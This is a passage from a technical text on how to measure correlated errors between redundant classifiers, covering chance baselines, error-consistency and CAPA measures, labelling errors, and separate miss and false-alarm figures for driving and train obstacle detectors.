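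The share in the last column does not by itself show how safe a pair is. The two fully connected networks give the same wrong label as each other on almost the same share of their joint errors as the two convolutional networks do. But a comparator would pass 112 wrong digits in 10,000 from the fully connected pair and only 21 from the convolutional pair.

### What chance alone would produce

Across Doran and Reif's ten pairs, the two classifiers gave the same wrong label in 71% to 96% of their joint errors. This is surprising only if independent classifiers would match much less often. They could also match often, because classifiers tend to favor particular wrong labels. For example, a classifier that misclassifies a 4 usually labels it a 9.

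Write a(w|t) for the probability that A gives label w when the true class is t, b(w|t) for the same probability for B, and π(t) for the share of demands on which t is the true class. If the two classifiers err independently within each true class, then

P(same wrong label) = Σ over t of π(t) × [Σ over w ≠ t of a(w|t) × b(w|t)]

For each true class, this calculation multiplies the two classifiers' probabilities of giving a particular wrong label and adds up the products over all the wrong labels. It then averages these sums over the true classes, weighting each class by how often it occurs. The inputs come from the two classifiers' confusion matrices, which show how often a classifier gives each label for each true class.

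Take ten classes and two classifiers that err independently on 2% of demands, whatever the true class. In a million demands, both are wrong on 400. How many of the 400 match depends on where the errors go:

- **Errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels:** the matching share is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, or 44 demands.
- **Both put 80% of their errors on the same look-alike class and spread the rest evenly:** the share is 0.8² + 8 × 0.025² = 64.5%, or 258 demands.
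- **Each puts 80% on a different look-alike class:** the share is 2 × 0.8 × 0.025 + 7 × 0.025² = 4.4%, or 18 demands.

The dependence ratio for simultaneous errors is exactly 1 in all three cases, yet a comparator would pass on 258 wrong labels in the second case and 18 in the third. Matching errors therefore do not necessarily indicate dependence between the classifiers, but they still defeat a voter. Engineers could reduce the number of wrong labels passed on by choosing classifiers that tend to give different wrong labels, even if they cannot reduce the number of joint errors.

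This class-wise baseline counts as chance any dependence that arises because both classifiers tend to confuse the same classes or because some classes are harder than others. Comparing results with it shows only whether particular inputs make the classifiers' errors coincide more often than that. If both learned to confuse cyclists with pedestrians from the same badly labelled pictures, the confusion has a common cause, but the baseline would still count it as chance. A result in line with the baseline is therefore no evidence that the channels are diverse. The baseline is also hard to estimate for good classifiers, because they make few errors. With ten classes, a confusion matrix has 90 cells for errors, so 200 errors average about two per cell.

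Two other baselines are common. The first assumes that each classifier guesses evenly among the wrong labels, so the chance of a match is 1/(r − 1) for r labels. For the second, an analyst takes the inputs that both classifiers got wrong, writes the labels they gave in two columns, one per classifier, shuffles one column and counts the matches. The average over many shuffles is the baseline.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used shuffling to compare OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions with four options each. Uniform guessing was a poor baseline because language models tend to choose some option positions more often than others. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding reordered the options.

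| Partner of GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed share | Shuffled baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

Two of the baselines are below the one third expected from guessing evenly among the three wrong options. This can happen when two models favour different letters, or when the shuffle ignores which option is right and so may move a wrong "B" to a question whose right answer is B. In the second case, evenly spread letters would match only a quarter of the time. Ding's findings hold in either case. If the true chance of a match is one third, the probability of ten or more matches is 0.9% in 15 joint errors and 0.4% in 14. But with only 12 to 15 joint errors per pair, the size of the excess is very uncertain.

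For classes with fixed meanings, ignoring the right answer is a much more serious mistake. Suppose each class in the ten-class example has a different look-alike, which is the same for both classifiers. Shuffling across all classes then gives a baseline of 10% instead of the correct 64.5%, which makes two independent classifiers appear strongly dependent. The shuffle has to take place within each true class, where its average approaches the value given by the class-wise formula.

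### Language models that agree when both are wrong

The largest counts of identical wrong answers come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The average over all pairs was 60%. Each question had three wrong options, so two wrong models choosing among them at random would agree one third of the time.

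They repeated the count for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the average was 42.3%. Each question had k options, with k between three and ten, so the baseline is the average of 1/(k − 1) over the questions, which is 12.7%.

Whether the Helm or the Hugging Face models are more alike depends on the correction for chance. Dividing the raw share by the baseline gives 1.8 for Helm and 3.3 for Hugging Face. Dividing the excess over the baseline by the largest possible excess reverses the order, giving 0.40 for Helm and 0.34 for Hugging Face. A report should therefore state the raw share and the baseline alongside any corrected figure.

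Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,100 of the Helm questions (about 22%), and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with its partner's errors about 5.5 points more often.

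A test on Colombian law shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models share wrong answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

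In Manrique and colleagues' study, the majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average accuracy of 74.6%. Their conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore broader than their results support. If the models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, the vote would reach about 98%, so shared errors lowered its accuracy by roughly 14 percentage points. But the vote lost to Gemini partly because the weaker models could outvote the strong ones, which could happen with independent errors too. An engineer deciding whether to build a 2oo3 system would learn more from a vote among the three best models.

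The 87% also cannot be compared directly with the 60% from Helm, which is an average over pairs. A figure for a whole group needs its own baseline. If the 87% is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, then a question that only one model missed always scores 100%. Two models choosing at random with equal probability among three wrong options would score 67% on average, because they score 50% even when their answers differ.

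### Error consistency and CAPA

Researchers who compare classifiers often report one number for similarity instead of the two joint error rates. The usual one is error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people. As *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, explains, the observed agreement is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. Then

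- expected agreement = P(A right) × P(B right) + P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)
- error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The two train classifiers in the earlier example choose among four labels, are each wrong on 2% of demands and are both wrong on 0.6%. They are both right on 96.6%, so the observed agreement is 97.2%. The expected agreement is 96.08%, and the error consistency is 0.29, which equals phi because the two error rates are equal. The calculation uses only whether each classifier is right or wrong, so the result is 0.29 whether the classifiers choose the same wrong label in all of their joint errors or in none.

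Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, to correct this. It keeps the formula (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) but changes what goes into it:

1. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same answer.
2. The expected agreement on wrong answers shrinks accordingly. CAPA multiplies P(A wrong) × P(B wrong) by 1/(r − 1), which assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong labels.
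3. If the models give a probability for each label, CAPA uses these instead of the top label. The observed agreement on an input is the sum, over all labels, of one model's probability times the other's. The average probability given to the right label takes the place of accuracy.

With two classes and only top labels, the first two changes have no effect, and CAPA equals error consistency. With four labels, the changes affect the result. If the train classifiers give the same wrong label on 0.2% of demands, the observed agreement is 96.8%, the expected agreement is 96.05%, and CAPA is 0.19.

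An assessor still can't read a comparator's failure rate from this figure. If none of the joint errors matched, the comparator would never pass on a wrong label, but CAPA would still be 0.14 because being right on the same inputs also counts as agreement. If all of them matched, the comparator would pass on a wrong label on 60 demands in 10,000, and CAPA would be 0.29.

The assumption of even spread also makes CAPA too high when classifiers confuse the same look-alike classes. Two independent classifiers that are each wrong on 30% of demands and confuse classes as in the ten-class example have a CAPA of 0.10 instead of 0. Goel and colleagues mention a variant for fixed classes that uses each model's own rate of wrongly giving each label. This variant pools the true classes, so it would correct for a label that a model overuses but not for look-alike pairs.

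Whether a similarity measure should use the models' probabilities depends on the adjudicator. Goel and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two classes, in which both models choose the first class each time and are right once. One model gives the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Error consistency is 1.00 and CAPA is 0.21, which they present as the more accurate description of the models' similarity. The difference in confidence matters if the adjudicator averages probabilities. But if it is a comparator that receives only the top labels, the models agree on both inputs, including the one they both get wrong, so 1.00 is the better description.

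*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that several models failed on different pictures from people, yet tended to make the same mistake when both failed. It used error consistency together with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same class when both are wrong. On moderately distorted photographs, two people shared their failures more than a person and a model did, but misclassification agreement between people and several models was close to that between two people. Xu and colleagues add that misclassification agreement is not very informative on easy pictures, where there are few errors to compare. An assessor with two good classifiers has the same problem, because both make few errors.

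Goel and colleagues also applied CAPA to 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did with their simpler count. Part of this trend could come from the test questions rather than from better channels being less diverse. Accurate models make few errors, and a disproportionate share of those are on questions with a very plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

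### Errors in the answer key and in the labels

A mistake in the key can make two correct classifiers appear to give the same wrong label, which is the pattern an assessor fears most. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 10,000 demands, and two classifiers with ten classes err independently on 2% of demands, with errors spread evenly. Both are actually wrong on about four demands, and their wrong labels match on fewer than one. But on about 48 of the 50 miskeyed demands, both give the true label, and the test records two matching errors. The test therefore shows 54 joint errors, 48 of them matching, when independent errors would produce six. The apparent dependence ratio is about 9, even though the classifiers err independently and the key is 99.5% correct.

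Questions can still have problems after careful review. Reviewers edited 93% of the full set of Colombian questions at least once before approving them. Manrique and colleagues then looked for the likely cause of failure in the ten multiple-choice questions that the fewest models answered correctly. They judged one ambiguous, one a matter of contested doctrine and one flawed, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two more were about a government resolution that nobody had given to the models. A shared failure on any of these five questions is therefore little evidence that the models share a weakness.

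Even a better answer key could not settle the correct class of some inputs. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 images of skin lesions that every model tested misclassified, compared with between zero and about three expected by chance. That estimate assumes every image was equally likely to be misclassified, so the result rules out little beyond equal difficulty. The paper lists image features, training biases, and shared data and architectures as possible explanations, and uses dermatologists' assessments of the same images to distinguish between them. If experts also disagree with the answer key on an image, the image itself may cause the shared error, and replacing one of the models would probably not remove it.

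Agreement among many models cannot establish which label is correct. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined images that a model had misclassified, then altered them. In one group of tests, the model kept its wrong label 61% of the time if at least three quarters of the other models had given the same label, and 27% of the time if no more than a quarter had. The paper warns that this cannot establish whether the original label was correct. A stable, widely shared "error" is expected when models share a mistake, but also when they correctly classify an image whose reference label is wrong.

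The practical remedy is to have someone who has not seen the classifiers' outputs relabel every joint error. This takes little work for good classifiers, since they make few joint errors. The two convolutional networks in Doran and Reif's test had only 24. But relabelling only the joint errors biases the result in the classifiers' favour, because it can only remove errors from the count. If both classifiers learned from labels with the same systematic mistake as the key, they reproduce the mistake and are counted as right. The person relabelling should therefore also check a random sample of the demands on which both classifiers agree with the key.

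Other inputs have several acceptable labels. If a person leads a horse across the track, "person" and "animal" are both reasonable. If the key lists only "person", two classifiers that both report "animal" appear to share a wrong label. The key should list every acceptable label, and a classifier should count as wrong only if its label is not on the list. Two correct classifiers can then disagree, as in the railway interlocking with two acceptable choices, so the comparator formula for stops needs an extra term for disagreements in which both are right.

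Finally, whether classifiers fail together can depend on the set of labels. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had language models label statements as showing solidarity with migrants, anti-solidarity, a mixture or neither. The models then divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four subtypes each, for ten labels in all. Their errors were correlated, which limited the benefit of combining the models. For example, they overused the label for solidarity based on belonging to the same group, where human annotators more often saw compassion. Two models that make this substitution share a wrong label under the ten-label scheme, but both are right under the four-label scheme. The human annotators also agreed less on the subtypes, so some of the subtype "errors" are departures from a standard that people do not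 share.

Labels that are too coarse hide errors. If a train should brake for a cow but only sound its horn for a fox, a test that labels both "animal" will count two classifiers as correct even when both mistake a cow for a fox.

Merging labels that lead to the same action removes distinctions the system does not need, but it can also make different wrong labels identical. Suppose there is a person on the track, and A reports "car" while B reports "lorry". A comparator that receives these labels detects the disagreement and stops the train. If engineers merge the two labels into "vehicle" before the comparison, the comparator passes on a wrong label. If they merge them only in the test records, the records show identical wrong outputs where the real system would have detected a disagreement. The count of identical wrong outputs therefore has to use the labels as they reach the adjudicator.

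## Separating hazardous from harmless errors

A wrong label causes harm only through the action the vehicle takes in response. Two classifiers can output the same wrong label and still trigger the right action, or output different labels that would both lead the vehicle to hit someone. An engineer therefore has to map labels to actions before counting hazardous errors.

### From labels to actions

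A delivery vehicle has two classifiers and brakes if either reports a pedestrian or a cyclist in its lane. The other two possible labels are plastic bag and clear road, and the vehicle drives on if each classifier reports one of these. The hypothetical confusion matrix below covers one classifier, with 1,000 test items in each true class. Each cell shows how many items received that label and the action assigned to it.

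| True class | "Pedestrian" | "Cyclist" | "Plastic bag" | "Clear road" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 960, brake | 25, brake | 5, drive on | 10, drive on |
| Cyclist | 60, brake | 915, brake | 5, drive on | 20, drive on |
| Plastic bag | 10, brake | 5, brake | 900, drive on | 85, drive on |
| Clear road | 2, brake | 1, brake | 7, drive on | 990, drive on |

The classifier gives 235 wrong labels. The vehicle still brakes for the 60 cyclists it labels as pedestrians, but not for the 20 it labels as clear road. Merging the labels that lead to the same action leaves 40 misses among 2,000 people and 18 false alarms among the other 2,000 items. The remaining 177 wrong labels, three quarters of the total, do not change the action.

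*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) defines the confusion matrix with each count divided by the number of items in the true class. This is useful because test sets often contain far more cyclists than an ordinary drive does. A miss rate per cyclist still applies to a different mix of traffic if the cyclists in the test are typical, but a total error count does not.

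Separate confusion matrices for two classifiers cannot show whether both missed the same cyclists. For each demand, the engineer has to reduce each classifier's label to whether it requests braking, then count the demands on which braking was necessary and neither classifier requested it. If A labels a cyclist as a plastic bag and B labels the same cyclist as clear road, the labels differ, but this is a joint miss because the vehicle drives on in either case.

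A correct label can also lead to the wrong action. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking firmly at once if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the side of the road. A position error of five metres, less than 3.5% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases, even though "vehicle" is the right label in both.

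For ride comfort, they therefore judge perception by the action it leads to. Let Q(s, a) be the quality of action a in the true scene s. Perception is good enough if

Q(s, action chosen from the perceived scene) ≥ Q(s, best action) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Marking the cells of a confusion matrix with actions is a cruder version of the same test.

### When a later stage uses the finer label

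Merging "pedestrian" and "cyclist" is safe only if no downstream component treats them differently, and motion prediction often does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, give pedestrians and vehicles different parameters in their safety rules. For open areas without lanes, they assume that in an emergency a pedestrian continues in a straight line while a vehicle moves along an arc.

Suppose a prediction module assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second and cyclists at up to 6. Someone comes into view 9 metres to the side of the lane, and the vehicle needs three seconds to stop. A cyclist could reach the lane in 1.5 seconds, so the vehicle must slow down immediately. If the classifier labels the cyclist a pedestrian, the module predicts at least 4.5 seconds and the vehicle waits. Some of the 60 cyclists in the "60, brake" cell would then be misses because the vehicle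 would brake too late. If both classifiers labelled the same cyclist a pedestrian, the merged records would show two correct results for a joint miss.

Engineers can check for this by replaying recorded drives, swapping one label for another in the same group and comparing the commands that the later stages send. If the commands differ in a way that affects safety, the labels have to stay separate.

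They can also change the later stage. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, suggests that when an object's class changes during tracking, the vehicle can assume the reasonable worst case for whatever the object might be. If the module assumed cycling speed for everyone, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian would no longer affect its speed prediction, but the vehicle would slow down for many pedestrians who are in no danger.

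### Separate joint figures for misses and false alarms

Joint misses occur only on demands with an obstacle and joint false alarms only on demands without one, so a pooled figure mixes two unrelated quantities. In this hypothetical test of two equally good classifiers, each frame is one demand:

| | Frames with an obstacle | Clear frames | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
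| Errors by each classifier | 20 misses | 990 false alarms | 1,010 |
| Joint errors | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Joint errors, if independent | 0.4 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Dependence ratio | 20 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Beta factor | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two classifiers jointly miss 20 times as many obstacles as independent classifiers would. They look almost independent in the pooled figures because there are about 50 false alarms for every miss, so those figures mostly reflect the false alarms.

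The dependence ratio for misses also changes with the choice of denominator. In a test with D frames,

dependence ratio = joint misses × D / (A's misses × B's misses)

With the 1,000 obstacle frames as the denominator, the ratio is 8 × 1,000 / (20 × 20) = 20. With all 100,000 frames, it is 2,000. The classifiers are no more alike in the second case; the ratio is 100 times larger only because the added frames contain no obstacles for either classifier to miss. The beta factor, which compares joint misses only with one classifier's misses, is 0.40 in both cases, although its expected value under independence falls from 0.02 to 0.0002.

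The sensible denominator for misses is the number of frames with an obstacle. How often obstacles occur depends on the route, and an assessor accounts for it separately when converting the joint miss rate into a hazard rate per hour.

### One-sided c-approximate independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye separate hazardous from harmless errors in arguing how much test data a self-driving car needs. A safety-critical miss occurs when perception treats a dangerous situation as safe, and a safety-critical ghost occurs when it treats a safe situation as dangerous. Ghosts can be hazardous because braking hard at speed can cause a rear-end collision. The target is at most one safety-critical error in 10⁹ hours of driving.

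Their design has three perception subsystems based on different technologies, and the car accepts the majority's judgement of whether a situation is dangerous. They do not require full independence. Two subsystems are "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(A and B fail) ≤ c × P(A fails) × P(B fails)

So c is an upper limit on the dependence ratio. The condition does not restrict negative dependence. They assume it holds for every pair of subsystems, separately for misses and for ghosts.

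As with any majority of three, the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the three pair probabilities. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair probability is at most c × p², which gives

P(majority misses) ≤ 3 × c × p²

The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6 × c × p². An assessor can use this bound without information about triple failures, but the bound can overstate the error probability by a factor of three if all three subsystems tend to fail together.

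They conclude from this that testing the subsystems separately, with about 10⁵ examples, can replace testing with 10⁹. If p is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target if c is at most about 1.7. The argument still holds for a somewhat larger c, because the amount of data required grows only with the square root of c.

But c is unlikely to stay constant as the subsystems improve. For two equally good subsystems, the dependence ratio is the beta factor divided by p. With a beta factor of 0.2, the ratio is 10 when p is 2%, but 20,000 when p is 10⁻⁵. At the higher ratio, the bound would be 12,000 times the target. To keep c at 1.7, the subsystems could share no more than about one failure in 60,000.

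Their case for a small c rests on how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, both suffer in fog, but a camera would tend to miss objects, while lidar would tend to report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light. This is a good reason to count misses and false detections separately, but they give no measurements to support it. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a contrary case, in which radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background, making it more likely that both will miss it.

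### Whether test data can establish c

Tests of each subsystem on its own provide no information about c. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that two subsystems jointly miss a danger no more than 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, engineers would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ hours of driving without a joint miss. Testing the complete system against its target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours, so establishing c by counting joint misses requires about six times as much driving as the test it was supposed to replace.

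Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 using phi. For two equally good channels that rarely fail,

P(both fail) ≈ phi × p + p²

Redundancy therefore delivers close to its full benefit only if phi is no larger than about p. Even if the true and measured values of phi are both zero, an estimate from N demands has an uncertainty of about z/√N, where z depends on the confidence level. Requiring z/√N ≤ p gives N ≥ z²/p². Since p² is the failure probability the whole system must achieve, this is about as much data as a direct test of the system would need. The approximation is rough with so few joint failures, but the direct count above also gives no saving.

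Another experiment gave each network a different view, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average phi between errors was about 0.24 for five networks that each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical images of letters. Different inputs helped, but a phi of 0.24 is still far too large. The experiment also counted any wrong digit as a failure, so it is weak evidence about how often a camera and a radar would miss the same pedestrian.

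The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which BMW used for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams, models the causes of dependence instead. In its introductory example, three sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. If the misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Supporting that figure directly would take about 100,000 encounters. If any given pair of sensors had no joint miss in 1,000 encounters, that would show only that the pair misses fewer than 0.3% of pedestrians together. For the two weaker sensors, that limit is about 500 times the product of their estimated miss rates.

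The framework therefore has engineers run planned test-track experiments to find which conditions, such as the speed of the car or the angle of another vehicle, affect each sensor. A weak influence stays in the model if it affects several sensors. Engineers then estimate each sensor's performance under these conditions, for instance for stationary objects only. This replaces a single c with the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent once the known shared causes are taken into account. This approach needs much less data, but the model will understate the joint miss rate if engineers overlook a shared cause.

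### The freight-train detector

For the freight-train detector, Gleirscher and colleagues define the hazard as a miss. A false alarm is not a hazard because a stopped freight train is in a safe state. In their assessment, the simulated environment produces only obstacles and degraded images, never a clear track.

Their planned chi-squared test, which compares the pixels that each channel relied on, would also use only images of obstacles on the track. If it found dependence, they would retrain the neural network on different data or change its structure. They describe no separate test for scenes without obstacles, so the plan would not produce a joint figure for false alarms. An operator would want that figure because the train brakes unless all three two-channel modules report a clear track, so one false alarm from any of the six channels would stop it.

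The pixel comparison is also a doubtful test for misses. Two channels that correctly detect the same obstacle should both rely on the pixels that show it. The test could then show strong dependence between two channels that are working well, and the engineers would retrain a good network.

Fog, snow or a sandstorm can spoil the images from both cameras, but Gleirscher and colleagues leave this common cause out of the test. They expect the sensors to detect it, because dense fog produces identical consecutive images with no discernible shapes, and a sandstorm or snow produces white noise. At least one channel would then raise a fault, and the train would make an emergency stop.

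This reasoning applies to every demand on which the train stops. Both channels can no longer detect the track, but the detector has not reported the track clear, so there is no joint miss.

It does not justify leaving out bad weather altogether. At two demands per day, the tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the detector to miss an obstacle on about 1.2 demands in a million. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog that blinds all six cameras. To stay within the tolerable rate, the train could fail to stop on only about one in 8,300 of those foggy demands, even if the detector never missed anything in clear weather.

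If the fault detectors all look for the same signs in images of the same fog, they would tend to fail together, making that level hard to reach. Yet the final calculation treats the three modules as independent even in fog.

In thinner fog, where shapes are still visible, the images do not match the description of a fault, but a distant obstacle may be invisible to both channels. Engineers should therefore keep foggy and snowy scenes in the test set and remove only the demands on which the system raised a fault and the train stopped in time. The safety case should also report how many demands were removed, because each one involved an emergency stop.

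### Equal losses from different errors

Once there are separate figures for misses and false alarms, it is tempting to combine them again by weighting each error by its cost. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, explains what such an average leaves out. Let a miss cost 1 and a false alarm cost a smaller amount f. Then

expected loss per demand = P(miss) + f × P(false alarm)

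where both probabilities are shares of all demands. If the expected loss is E, a classifier that only ever misses fails on a share E of demands. One that only raises false alarms fails on a larger share, E/f. Salako proves that among all classifiers with the same expected loss, the most reliable are those whose every failure is a miss. They fail least often, but each failure causes the largest possible loss.

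The same trade-off affects redundant pairs. Suppose that an unnecessary stop costs 1% as much as a collision, and that engineers test two pairs of classifiers on 100,000 demands, with braking whenever either classifier reports an obstacle:

| | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Joint misses | 10 | 1 |
| Unnecessary stops | 100 | 1,000 |
| All system failures | 110 | 1,001 |
| Total loss | 11 | 11 |

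Pair P has about a ninth as many failures as the other pair and the same total loss, but it lets the vehicle hit ten times as many obstacles. The tie in total loss also depends on how stops are weighted. If a stop counts 0.1% as much as a collision, the loss is 10.1 for P and 2.0 for the other pair. An assessor who sees only the average loss cannot tell that P has a problem with joint misses.

Salako also studies adjudicators that minimise expected loss. Two alarm channels can produce four combinations of outputs, and the adjudicator must either raise an alarm or stay silent for each, so there are 16 possible rules. Choosing the best rule requires the probability of each combination when an alarm is due and its probability when one is not. These are joint probabilities for the two channels, and misses and false alarms need separate ones.

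In one of Salako's numerical examples, a false alarm carries a loss of 0.3. Both channels are silent on 29% of demands, and an alarm is due on a third of those. The rule with the lowest expected loss raises an alarm when both channels are silent. The published probabilities imply that this rule misses an alarm on 5.5% of demands and makes an error of either kind on 29%. The rule with the fewest errors stays silent when both channels do, and it is wrong on 19% of demands but misses an alarm on 15%.

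Salako finds that when misses are rare and false alarms carry little loss, the most reliable classifier can be more than 100 times as accurate as a loss-minimising adjudicator with the same expected loss. This result comes from 100,000 randomly generated sets of probabilities, so it shows that large gaps are possible but not that they are common in real systems.

### Counting only hazardous errors

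Weast, writing for Intel, argues that a perception error should count as a failure only if it could lead to a safety incident. Missing an object a mile away or 50 metres off the side of the road does not endanger anyone. Weast also questions whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. If two channels often missed the same distant objects, a count of all joint misses could be large even though the vehicle was safe.

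Weast's criterion is whether the vehicle can still follow the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, the formulas for safe distances and emergency responses that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. Software can check this on recorded drives. The resulting count is much more relevant to a safety case than a count of wrong labels.

The main drawback of counting only hazardous errors is that few events remain. Weast proposes two subsystems that each run for 10⁴ hours between hazardous failures. Assuming independence, Weast multiplies the two figures to get 10⁸ hours, above a goal of 10⁷, and expects a fleet of 100 vehicles to demonstrate the figure for one subsystem within a few months. In three months of continuous driving, the fleet would cover about 216,000 hours, and a subsystem that just met its target would fail about 22 times. Even if the other subsystem shared none of those failures,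 the beta factor could be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. The goal of 10⁷ hours requires a beta factor of no more than 0.1%. Showing that would take about 3,000 hazardous failures with none shared, or 34 years of driving by the same fleet.

Counting milder errors would provide more data, but the dependence between channels may be quite different for these errors than for hazardous ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this objection to counting disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over. Disengagements are far more common than accidents, but the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably doesn't hold in the rare, difficult cases. A broad count can still help engineers find weaknesses that two channels share, but it can't provide the beta factor for hazardous errors.

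A hazard-based count is also only as reliable as the hazard analysis behind it, and experts disagree even about whether false alarms are hazardous. Weast regards them as uncomfortable but safe if other drivers keep their distance, but notes that people often follow too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count ghosts as safety-critical, and the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* sets a separate safety requirement for unwarranted emergency braking. Under these different views, the same test drives would produce different numbers of hazardous joint errors.

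Gottschalk and colleagues deliberately keep apparently harmless frames in their estimate of the test data required. They point out that fatal accidents involving automated driving have begun in situations that people would not have considered critical. If the analysis wrongly classes an error as harmless, two channels can make that error together any number of times and none of these failures will be counted as hazardous.

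Even a correct analysis can go out of date, because a higher speed limit or a new version of the planning software can make a harmless error dangerous. Engineers should store each channel's original label for every demand, along with the vehicle's speed and the command it carried out. If the analysis changes, they can reclassify the recorded errors, and they need new drives only where the new software would have put the vehicle in situations that the old recordings do not contain.

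## Scores, abstentions and object detections

Most classifiers calculate a score before they report a label. Each of the train's two classifiers might give every frame a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an obstacle is, and signal for braking if the score exceeds a threshold. A score of 0.4 on a frame with an obstacle is a miss at a threshold of 0.5 but a correct report at 0.3. Moving the threshold changes each classifier's miss rate and the share of misses that the two have in common, so the pair's beta factor depends on the thresholds chosen.

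### Scores become failures at a threshold

Let a channel's error on an obstacle be the amount by which its score falls short of an ideal classifier's. Suppose that the errors of A and B follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5, and that a channel misses the obstacle when its error exceeds some limit. With the limit at the median, each channel misses half the obstacles, and the probability that both miss the same one is

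1/4 + arcsin(0.5) / 2π = 1/3

B therefore shares two thirds of A's misses. Lowering the braking threshold raises the limit, so that only larger errors count as misses:

| Misses by each channel | Beta factor | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 0.17 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 54 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | about 1,000 |

The correlation is 0.5 in every row. Far in the tail, the beta factor falls towards zero, but more slowly than the miss rate, so the dependence ratio keeps rising. An engineer using the beta factor could therefore report that dependence between the two models fades as the threshold drops, while another using the dependence ratio could report that it grows sharply for the same models.

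The correlation does not even determine how the beta factor behaves at low miss rates. *An Introduction to Copulas* (Haugh, 2016) lists as a fallacy the belief that the separate distributions and the correlation determine the joint distribution. The joint t distribution is a counterexample. It results from dividing two correlated normal errors by the same random factor. Occasionally this factor is small, which makes both errors large at once, as thick fog might. With four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, the beta factor at the median is again 2/3, so tests there could not distinguish this pair from the normal pair. In the tail, however, the beta factor levels off at about 0.25, and at one miss in 100,000 this pair would fail together about 25 times as often as the normal pair.

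Dependence in the tail can also be one-sided. Haugh simulates 5,000 points from each of two joint distributions, both with a correlation of about 0.7. One is much more likely to produce large joint movements, but only in one direction. Two channels whose errors followed that distribution could share their worst misses without sharing their worst false alarms.

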